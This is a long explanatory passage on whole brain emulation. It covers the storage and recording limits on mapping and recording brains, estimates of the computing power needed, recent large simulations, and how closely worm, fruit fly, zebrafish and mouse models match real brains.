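Storage is a large but more manageable problem. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had about 16 zettabytes of storage in 2025. Uncompressed images of one human brain would fill at least an eighth of that. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold and keep them good enough for tracing, which would reduce the total to about 16 to 22 exabytes.

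The finished map would be far smaller. Mineault describes a connectome as a table in which each entry is the number of synapses from one neuron to another. The table for a human brain would have about 7 × 10²¹ entries, but nearly all of them would be zero, because each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. Researchers could store only the connections that exist, which Schons estimates would take 1 to 10 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

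### Why recording is harder than mapping

A wiring map doesn't determine many of the neurons' properties, so researchers also need recordings of a living brain. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual cells. The table compares how much researchers have mapped and recorded. The recording figures are from Schons and Zanichelli and colleagues, as of 2025.

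| Animal | Neurons | Mapped at the level of synapses | Recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Whole nervous system | About 50% |
| Fruit fly | About 160,000 | Whole central nervous system | About 1% |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, connectome unfinished | About 80% |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain's volume | 1% to 2% |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0.0001% of the brain's volume | Close to 0% |

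Recording works best in zebrafish because their larvae are small and transparent. Even so, the recordings capture only about one image per second, which is too slow to show individual spikes.

Most of the larger recordings use calcium imaging. Researchers genetically modify neurons to produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the neuron fires. They can watch up to a million neurons in a mouse this way, but the glow fades slowly, so several spikes often blur together. Voltage imaging detects the electrical change directly and can show single spikes. However, its signals are weaker, and the bright light it needs damages cells, so sessions usually last only minutes.

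Living tissue also limits how deep a microscope can image, because its cells scatter and absorb light. The best methods reach a little over one millimetre, while a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Adding more light eventually heats or harms the tissue.

There is also a trade-off between the number of neurons and the speed of recording. If a single beam visits N neurons F times per second, the time it can spend on each visit is:

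t = 1 / (N × F)

If the beam visits each of a million neurons once per second, the time per visit, t, is a millionth of a second. To catch individual spikes, the beam might have to visit each neuron 200 times per second, which leaves 5 billionths of a second per visit. A fluorescent molecule takes roughly that long to give off its light. Researchers can use several beams, but their combined light can't exceed what the brain can safely absorb.

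Electrodes are fast enough to detect every spike, but each one records only nearby cells. In one study of patients during surgery, a thin probe with hundreds of recording sites recorded about 100 neurons at a time. At that rate, recording a whole human brain would take 860 million probes, which would destroy the tissue they were meant to record. Brain scanners such as fMRI cover the whole brain without surgery, but each point in the image averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons over a second or more.

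Researchers can cut up a preserved brain, send the pieces to thousands of microscopes and take years to image them, whereas they have to record a living brain all at once and without harming it. More money therefore helps with mapping much more than with recording. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every five years. At that rate, it would grow from today's million to a whole mouse brain in about 30 years and a human brain in about 80. Optical methods have recently sped up the trend, but physical limits may stop it long before then.

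Schons suggests getting around the problem by training an AI system to predict a neuron's activity from its structure. Researchers would record two small volumes of brain in each of many animals, one from the same region in every animal and one from a region that varies. They would then map both volumes with molecular labels, and the system would learn how structure and activity are related. If it worked, it could estimate the activity of neurons that nobody had recorded. Schons considers this the most promising path for large brains, but says it is unproven and might fail entirely. The first cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with both a map and recordings cost about $100 million, and he estimates that training such a system could require hundreds or thousands of hours of recordings from volumes of that size.

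## How much computing power would a running copy need?

Once researchers have enough maps and recordings to build a model of a brain, they need a computer to run it. Computer speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. People who ask how many FLOP/s it takes to match a brain may mean how much computation it takes to run a biological copy, with its neurons, synapses and spikes, or how much it takes to do what the brain does by any method.

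Running an accurate copy of a brain takes at least as much computation as the most efficient way of doing the brain's work, because the copy is itself one way of doing that work. It may take far more. An ordinary phone can run a program that beats the world chess champion, while a copy of the champion's brain would need a supercomputer. Biology also adds steps that an engineer could skip. For example, synapses sometimes fail to pass on a spike, so a brain may need several of them to send a message reliably, and a copy has to include them all.

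### Estimates for a copy

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the cost of a copy in their 2008 roadmap by multiplying three numbers: how many quantities the model keeps track of, how many operations it takes to update each one, and how many updates there are per second. At level 6, which includes the cell's chemistry, they assumed 10¹⁸ quantities, 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second:

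10¹⁸ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

The table gives their estimates for a human brain running in real time. The last column shows how long El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, would take to compute one second of brain activity if it ran at its full 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and had enough memory.

| Level | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s | El Capitan's time for one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | Under a thousandth of a second |
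| 4. Spiking neurons | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | About 0.6 seconds |
| 5. Ion channels and currents | 10,000 | 10²² | About an hour and a half |
| 6. Cell chemistry | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | About two months |
| 7. Proteins | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | Nearly 2 years |
| 8. Protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | About 18 years |
| 9. Positions of complexes | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | About 18,000 years |
| 10. Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | Far longer than the age of the universe |

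These estimates are only orders of magnitude, and Sandberg and Bostrom call them "quite debatable". At level 4, for instance, performing ten operations for each of 10¹⁵ synapses 1,000 times per second would take 10¹⁹ FLOP/s rather than 10¹⁸. The cost of a copy depends much more on the level of detail it needs than on how fast computers improve.

The roadmap also forecast when $1 billion would buy a computer fast enough for level 4. Its optimistic estimate, based on supercomputer trends, was about 2008, and its cautious estimate, based on ordinary computers, was about 2023. The cautious estimate was close, since El Capitan passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2024 and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of a supercomputer at $600 million.

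Zanichelli and colleagues made newer estimates for two fairly simple models. One uses point neurons. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with ion channels and lets synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. Their figures for a mouse come to between 0.3 million and 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons cost the same, 86 billion of them would need:

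- Speed: 86 × 10⁹ × 0.3 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, up to 86 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- Memory: 86 × 10⁹ × 15 kilobytes ≈ 1.3 petabytes, up to 86 × 10⁹ × 30 kilobytes ≈ 2.6 petabytes.

The top speed is about 30,000 times lower than the roadmap's figure for level 5, although both models include ion channels. Most of the difference comes from how finely they represent each neuron's shape. The roadmap used 10,000 compartments per neuron, and the newer model uses five. If five are enough, existing supercomputers are fast enough to run a human brain. If each neuron needs hundreds, the required speed rises in proportion.

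Human neurons may also take more computing power to simulate than mouse neurons, because the larger dendrites of human cortical neurons may need more compartments and synapses in a model. But only about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cortex. Most of the others are tiny cells in the cerebellum that receive a few inputs each. If every cortical neuron needed three times as much computing power as the mouse figure, and the rest matched that figure, the total would rise by only 37%.

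Neither model includes neuromodulation, glia or lasting changes in synapses, so a copy based on either could not form new long-term memories. Storing one more four-byte number for each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would add 0.4 to 4 petabytes. Simulating a body and surroundings would take much less computing power than simulating the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, a few per cent of the lowest figure for the brain.

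### Why memory and data transfer are tighter limits

The most advanced AI processors of 2025 have 288 gigabytes of fast memory each, so holding 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes would take about 4,500 to 9,000 of them. Each processor can also do more than 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so fewer than 200 would be enough for the arithmetic if they ran at full speed. A copy that runs ten times slower than a brain needs a tenth of the computing speed but the same amount of memory, because the computer still has to store every synapse.

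Reading the memory quickly enough is harder still. Simulations typically advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. A processor that reads 8 terabytes per second takes 36 milliseconds to read 288 gigabytes. If the processor had to read all of that data at each step, the copy would run 360 times slower than a brain.

An event-driven program avoids most of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire once per second on average, each synapse is active in only one step out of 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven updating to reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude. The mouse figures are plausible only for a program that uses this method or a similar one, because a neuron with 5,000 synapses would otherwise need at least 50 million operations per second for its synapses alone. The savings shrink when many neurons fire at once, and event-driven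 methods are hard to apply to ion channels, which change continuously.

The spikes also have to travel between processors. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, using 18,432 of the separate computers, or nodes, that make up the machine. Each of the program's processes sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages of only 357 bytes. Network links work efficiently with messages of several thousand bytes, so sending each message separately would have used only about 4% of the available capacity. The software therefore combines messages going the same way. It also sends spikes early, using the natural delay before a spike reaches its target.

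Even so, the simulation averaged 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of those nodes' peak. The processors used little of their capacity for arithmetic because spikes make a program fetch small pieces of data from scattered places.

Hardware trends have made this imbalance worse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, these rates make arithmetic 243 times as fast, but reading memory only about ten times as fast and moving data between chips about five times as fast. Total memory has also lagged. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the computing speed of a leading supercomputer from 2004, but only 540 times the memory. El Capitan is fast enough to run the roadmap's level 4 model, but its 5.4 petabytes of memory could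 hold only the models scaled up from the mouse.

### The largest simulations so far

In November 2025, a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of a mouse's entire cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses (paper by Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues, announced by the University of Electro-Communications, 2025). It is unusually detailed for its size. Each neuron is a branching tree of compartments, and the program tracks the flow of ions and the voltage in each compartment (Allen Institute, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*).

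The simulation used 145,728 nodes. The blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that it took about 32 seconds to compute one second of activity. If the computing power needed grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would take about 1,800 machines of that size, and they would still run about 32 times slower than a brain.

The team took the cells' properties and pattern of connections from the Allen Institute's databases, which combine measurements from many mice. The databases show the cell types and which regions connect, but not every synapse in any one animal.

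A second project concerns JUPITER, a German supercomputer with some 24,000 processors, according to IEEE Spectrum. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, calculated that JUPITER should be able to hold a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, but they did not run one that large. Tangermann's article on the work, *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, went further than the paper, reporting that researchers had shown such a network could run on JUPITER.

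Their largest actual run had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 graphics processors of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. That is about 1% of the neurons in the planned network. For larger sizes, they had four processors build their share of a much bigger network without simulating any activity, then measured how much memory this took. The tests used point neurons, each receiving 11,250 connections from other neurons chosen at random from the whole network.

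Golosio and colleagues also ran a more realistic model of 32 mostly visual areas of a macaque's cortex. It had 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, and the connections between areas came from studies that traced nerve fibres in real monkeys. It ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics processors. Researchers at the same German centre have built a similar model of one side of the human cortex, but it has only 3.5 million neurons, according to EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level*.

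CerebroSim, the LineShine simulation, did run at full size, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The main phase took 48 to 49 minutes of computation, plus some time waiting for spikes to travel between processors. The paper does not report how much brain activity this phase covered, so its speed cannot be compared with a brain's. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each small block of the brain and the strength of the connections between blocks. Within those limits, the program assigned individual connections at random, and their strengths never changed.

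Random wiring also reduced the memory the simulation needed. Instead of storing a neuron's synapses, the program can regenerate them from a formula each time the neuron fires, because the formula always gives the same random-looking results. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original amount. A copy of a real brain would have to store its synapses, because they depend on the brain's growth and experience and no known formula reproduces them. The simulation is like a version of *War and Peace* in which each chapter has the right length and mix of letters, but the letters are in random order. Thomas Nowotny, a University of Sussex researcher quoted by Tangermann, similarly says that scientists can make simulations the size of a brain but not simulations of the brain.

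Speed also matters if a copy has to learn. At 32 times slower than real time, a day's experience would take about a month, and 20 years of growing up would take 640 years. Earlier simulations were often slower. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes one with 6 billion neurons on Japan's K computer that needed 322 seconds to simulate each second of activity. Small networks can run much faster. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites special-purpose hardware that simulates a standard model of a small patch of cortex at 20 times real-time speed, but nobody has come close to that speed with a whole mammalian brain.

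### How much computing do the brain's abilities need?

Joseph Carlsmith addressed this question in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know what speed of computer would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He considered four methods:

- Mechanistic: estimate the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
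- Functional: find a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, then scale up the cost to the whole brain.
- Limit: use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to calculate the most computation it could be doing.
- Communication: use the amount of information that parts of the brain can send one another as a guide to how much they compute.

The mechanistic method is the simplest to work through. It assumes the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average, and each spike takes 1 to 100 operations to process. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high ones give 10¹⁷. The roadmap's estimate for spiking neurons is higher because its model updates 1,000 times per second whether or not a spike arrives.

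The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information uses at least kT ln 2 of energy. Here k is a physical constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that uses 20 watts can therefore erase at most:

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The true figure is probably much lower, because cells use far more energy than the minimum needed to erase a bit. Carlsmith did not reach a numerical estimate with the communication method.

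He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. The earlier estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom collected range even more widely, from 10¹² to 10²⁸. The highest is based on the assumption that the brain computes with microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, at intervals of a billionth of a second.

Carlsmith's mechanistic method estimates the computing speed needed to run a simplified copy of the brain. That speed would be enough if his assumptions about neurons are right, but the estimate doesn't show how little a completely different method could need. The functional method comes closer to estimating that minimum, but computers have matched only a few parts of the brain well enough to compare.

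### Forecasts based on the brain's computing capacity

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the functional method long before Carlsmith. The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement before sending signals to the brain. Moravec estimated from his experience with robot vision that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the same job. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina, so he put the brain's capacity at roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

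In 1988, Moravec used a lower figure of 10¹³ and expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010. Ten years later, he used the higher figure and expected affordable computers to do so in the 2020s. Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. In 1999, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed around 2020 and that machines would show human-level intelligence by 2029.

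Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. In 2004, a Japanese supercomputer was already running at four times his 1988 figure. By the early 2020s, graphics cards costing one or two thousand dollars could do about 10¹⁴ low-precision operations per second. The $1,000 computer Kurzweil forecast was at least a hundred times slower than he expected.

They did much worse as forecasts of ability. Roadrunner, an American supercomputer, reached 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in May 2008, more than Moravec thought a human mind needed and more than Carlsmith later judged would probably be enough. But nobody had software that could make it hold a conversation or recognise everyday objects as well as a child can. If Carlsmith's figure is right, a lack of computing speed was not the obstacle in 2008.

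Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for this in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She asked how much computation it would take to train a system, as well as to run it, and when someone would be able to afford that. Her target was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her anchors was the computation a brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a billion seconds (about 32 years) comes to:

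10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

Another anchor was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to estimates between these extremes. For those, she assumed a model about as large as the brain and used trends in machine learning to predict how many examples it would need. The result depends heavily on how long each example is. If a model does 10¹⁶ operations per second and needs 10¹⁴ examples, training takes 10³⁰ operations when each example lasts a second and 3.6 × 10³³ when each lasts an hour.

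Cotra's median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, partly because she had come to think that training on short examples was more likely to work. Her estimate of the brain's computing capacity was not the main reason for the change.

In 2021, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also stressed that the computation required depends on what researchers know. A better method could achieve the same result with far less computation, and researchers can't use biology to predict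 when someone will find one.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a year. This is a reasonable defence of the higher anchors, because computing power can make up for some lack of insight, but it is weaker for the lower ones. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, roughly 20 times Cotra's raw figure for a human upbringing. GPT-4 could write essays and pass professional exams, but it could not learn lasting lessons from its conversations as a child can. Cotra had expected something like this and had raised the childhood anchor about a thousandfold because AI systems learn less efficiently than people.

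Yudkowsky's point also applies to running a system. A large language model does about two operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes ten tokens per second, faster than most people talk, therefore needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a five-hundredth of what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a brain. Machines have matched people at some kinds of writing with far less computing capacity than a brain seems to have. Supercomputers that exceeded the brain's apparent capacity went years without matching people at much simpler tasks.

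Moravec was still right that AI researchers needed much faster computers. Neural networks improved greatly once researchers could train them on graphics processors, and many of the abilities he hoped for appeared in the decade he named. But faster computers would have allowed that progress whether the brain's capacity was 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the timing is weak evidence for any particular estimate of that capacity.

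## How well do the brain models built so far reproduce real brains?

Supercomputers can already run as many model neurons as a human brain has, but a network with random connections is not a copy of anyone's brain. To find out whether a model behaves like a real brain, researchers have to compare the two, and Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the field has no standard tests for this. They want tests that go beyond predicting activity and include behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances. A full copy would also have to learn, and a copy of a particular animal would have to resemble that animal. This gives five questions to ask about a model:

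- Does it predict activity that its builders did not use to set it up?
- If someone stimulates or silences a neuron, does the rest of the model respond as the brain would?
- Does it make a simulated or robotic body act like the animal?
- Does experience change it in the way that experience changes the animal?
- Is it more like the animal it came from than like others of the same species?

A model can predict new recordings accurately but fail to predict what happens when an experimenter changes the brain's activity. Suppose neuron C makes both A and B fire. A model could learn to predict B from A, and its predictions would hold for new recordings. But if an experimenter silenced A, the model would predict that B falls silent, while the real B would keep firing because of C. An emulation should get this right, because it is supposed to reproduce the causes of the activity.

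A simulated body can also move realistically even when the brain model controlling it is wrong. The model produces neural activity, but the body needs instructions for its joints, so the builders add software that translates one into the other. If they train this software until the body moves well, it can compensate for the model's errors.

Suppose a model has two neurons. In one situation only neuron 1 is active, and the body should turn 5 degrees. In another both are active, and it should turn 3 degrees. The translator can multiply neuron 1's activity by 5 and neuron 2's by −2, then add the results, which gives the right answer both times. If someone rewires the model so that only neuron 2 is active in the first situation, training will swap the two multipliers, and the body will move exactly as before. Researchers can therefore test whether the wiring matters by scrambling it, training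 the translator again and seeing whether the behaviour gets worse.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

Nobody has built a complete emulation of even the worm *C. elegans*, which ought to be the easiest animal to copy because it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. The diagram did not show how strong each synapse was, or reliably show whether it excited or inhibited the next cell. Most of the worm's neurons also respond with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, so a model neuron that fires at a threshold does not suit them. For decades, researchers could record only a few of the neurons at a time, so they had little data for fitting or testing a model.

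In 2023, researchers at Princeton University published the results of stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time and recording how the others responded. The wiring diagram predicted the spread of activity poorly, partly because some chemical signals travel outside the synapses. With 302 neurons, there are 302 × 301 = 90,902 possible influences of one neuron on another, and some may depend on what else the worm is doing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, methods like this now support proposals to work out how every neuron in a small nervous system responds to its inputs.

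Modellers have meanwhile built partial models of worms. OpenWorm, an open-source project, has been developing a virtual worm since 2011. In 2024, a team led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a model with 136 detailed neurons and a soft body driven by 96 muscle cells. The team adjusted the connections until the model's neurons tended to be active in the same combinations as in recordings from real worms. The virtual worm then moved towards food in a zigzag, as real worms do.

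This is a better test than running the neurons without a body, but the model has only 45% of the worm's neurons. As in the example with A, B and C, different causes can also make the same neurons active together, so a model can match those combinations without matching their causes. A real worm can also learn to avoid the smell of bacteria that made it ill, and the model would need rules for changing its connections to do the same.

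### A fly brain built from its wiring

Models of the fruit fly have come further. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned FlyWire's map of a fly's brain into a working model with very little other information. They built it in four steps:

1. They included all 127,400 neurons that people had proofread in the version of the map they used.
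2. They made every neuron an identical point neuron. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and if it reaches −45, the neuron fires and returns to rest.
3. They used software's predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter to decide whether it excited or inhibited its targets.
4. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses.

If a connection has n synapses, its strength w is:

w = ± n × 0.275 millivolts

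The sign is positive for a neuron that excites its targets and negative for one that inhibits them. When a neuron fires, w is added to the input g of the target neuron, and this input fades within a few milliseconds. The target's voltage v changes at the rate:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

Voltages are in millivolts and times in milliseconds. Without input, the voltage leaks back to −52, so modellers call this a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The input fades faster than the voltage can respond. By these figures, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so a neuron usually needs several spikes close together.

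Most of the numbers came from earlier measurements or models of flies. The team fitted only one, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times per second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the tube through which a fly feeds.

The team then stimulated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on live flies. The table shows some of the comparisons.

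| What the model had to identify | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types known to respond to sugar | 10 | 10 |
| Which of these can make the proboscis extend | 10 | 8 |
| Cell types known to be necessary for the response to sugar | 5 | 3 |
| Whether a cell type is necessary for the response to water | 11 | 9 |
| Whether stimulating a cell type extends the proboscis | 106 | 101 |

They also ran the check suggested by the two-neuron example. With the real wiring, sugar activated MN9 in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it did so in only 1 of 100, so the result clearly depended partly on the fly's wiring.

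Some of the model's predictions were new. It predicted that a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e would suppress feeding except when the fly tasted strong sugar, and live flies behaved that way. Earlier research had suggested that these neurons attracted flies to weak salt. The model also predicted how two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae would affect a neuron that triggers grooming. The groups had 103 and 78 synapses onto that neuron, and recordings confirmed the prediction that only the first would activate it strongly, although one might expect both to activate it based on synapse counts alone.

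### How accurate is the fly model?

News coverage gave the model a higher score than its makers did. Futurism reported that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The same figure appears in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, a repost of an announcement by Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the neurotechnology company Eon Systems. Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of 164 predictions agreed with their experiments. Excluding the 106 cell types in the last row of the table, the figure was 84%.

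The press figure may come from that last row, since 101 out of 106 is 95%. But only 14 of the 106 cell types made the proboscis extend, so always predicting "no movement" would have been right 87% of the time. The model correctly identified 10 of the 14 and wrongly predicted movement for one other cell type. This is a good result for such a simple model, but it doesn't mean the model predicts 95% of what a fly does.

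The model's errors show what it leaves out. A neuron called Phantom makes a live fly extend its proboscis, probably by silencing another neuron that normally holds the response back. The model doesn't reproduce this effect. Its neurons are all silent until something stimulates them, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model's prediction for another neuron, Usnea, was also wrong. Usnea seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include.

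The model's results depend heavily on how it treats glutamate, a common neurotransmitter that can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. The team assumed that it always inhibits them. When they assumed the opposite, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. Changing the strength of every synapse by 30% did much less harm, and accuracy stayed between 85% and 88%.

The model does well on the second of the five questions, at least for the circuits that control feeding and grooming. Shiu and colleagues do not expect its exact firing rates to be right, and it cannot learn. Its success may also depend on the animal. Mineault notes that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring determines much of what they do, while the mammalian cortex depends more on learning.

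Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, dealt with the missing information differently. They modelled 64 types of neuron in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The connectome determined which neurons were connected, and neurons of the same type had the same properties. That left 734 unknown numbers, which they set by training the network to detect motion in videos. They did not train it on recordings of neurons, but it accurately predicts which neurons in living flies respond to different images, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*.

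This method uses knowledge of what a circuit does to make up for missing knowledge of its components. The team knew that this part of the brain detects motion, so they could train their model to do the same. This would be much harder for a brain region whose job nobody can describe precisely. Shiu and colleagues did not need to give their model a task, but they needed to know which neurons detect sugar and which ones move the proboscis. Neither team needed a full explanation of how the fly's brain works.

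### Flies with virtual bodies

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Wissner-Gross called it "a copy of a biological brain". The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious. It describes a combination of the brain model by Shiu and colleagues, the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, and an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

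1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Virtual dust, for example, activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body.
4. Separate software turns these commands into movements, which change what the fly senses.

A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon uses only a few, including two for steering and one for walking speed, and its engineers set by hand how strongly most of them affect the body. The software that moves the legs learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon compares this approach to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The model includes vision, but Eon calls the vision somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect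 on what the simulated fly does. The model largely leaves out learning, hunger and hormones.

The connectome therefore helps determine when the virtual fly eats or grooms itself, and the 2024 experiments give some reason to trust those responses. But the coordinated leg movements that make the video look lifelike come from the trained software.

The neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her team showed that walking is weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. They connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes. Worms have no legs, but after training with rewards, this "digital sphinx" could walk. Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the visual model, said that a random network might also make Eon's fly walk, and that Eon had not published enough detail to show whether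 its model was more accurate than a random network. Philip Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, agreed that the fly is "not a full blown copy".

The Transmitter reports that Eon trained its fly with deep reinforcement learning, the method Brunton used, but Eon says it used imitation learning and settings chosen by hand. The criticism of the walking applies in either case, because the connectome did not produce the leg movements. The sphinx doesn't show that the feeding response would persist with a different brain, and the earlier shuffling test suggests it would not. Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* called it an important answer to sensational claims about such models. They also thought the paper overstated the quality of existing connectomes and neglected earlier work on worms.

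Many more virtual flies appeared in September 2026, after researchers published the male fly's connectome. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly’s Brain* (2026) describes a version of *Doom* in which each image stimulates the model's sensory neurons and the resulting activity controls the game. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, in the hope that the model will learn. Another programmer used the connectome to play *Super Mario 64*, and HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* reports that Mario hopped about and ran into walls.

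Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and concluded that most did not show a complete loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The creator of a simulated fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said that it had learned a single song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects added a large trainable network on top of the connectome, or ran the training process through the connectome itself. Mineault thought these projects were fun, but said that in such cases "the connectome is beside the point". Real flies don't play *Doom*, so the results also can't be compared with natural behaviour.

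The new map could still lead to better models. It includes the nerve cord, so a model could control virtual legs through the fly's own motor circuits instead of software trained to walk. Mineault calls this a potential game changer but says getting the whole loop to work with an intact connectome remains a research problem.

### Predicting activity in fish and mice

For animals with no complete connectome, researchers have concentrated on predicting neural activity. In 2025, a team from Google, Harvard and Janelia released ZAPBench, a test based on a two-hour recording of about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish. The fish watched several kinds of moving patterns during the recording. Given a short stretch of activity, a program has to predict the next 32 images, which cover about half a minute. Its score is the average size of its errors:

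error = average of |predicted activity − actual activity|

This score should be compared with that of a very simple forecast. If a neuron's brightness is nearly always close to 10, a program that always predicts 10 will have a small error without having learned anything about the brain. The glow that reveals activity also fades slowly, so repeating the latest image is often a good way to predict the next one. The best programs beat simple forecasts, but they became less accurate the further ahead they predicted.

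The team is also mapping the connectome of the same fish. Once the map is ready, researchers can test how much the wiring improves the predictions, if at all. None of the first programs used the wiring, so none would have been an emulation even if its predictions had been perfect.

A model of the mouse's visual cortex, published in *Nature* in 2025, predicts how neurons respond to what a mouse sees. According to The Debrief, the team recorded neurons in 14 awake mice as they watched natural videos. They trained an artificial neural network to predict the responses, and it could then predict responses to unfamiliar kinds of images, such as moving dots. It also needed little new data to adapt to another mouse. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, compares it to a flight simulator, because scientists could try experiments on the model before using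 a real animal.

This model does much better on the first of the five questions than a program that works only with familiar images. But it is a simulation of part of the brain, not an emulation, because it calculates each neuron's response from the video and the mouse's behaviour without reproducing the connections between neurons. Deleting one neuron from the model doesn't change the predictions for the others, whereas silencing a neuron in a real cortex can change the activity of the cells it connects to.

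### Promises and results for the human brain

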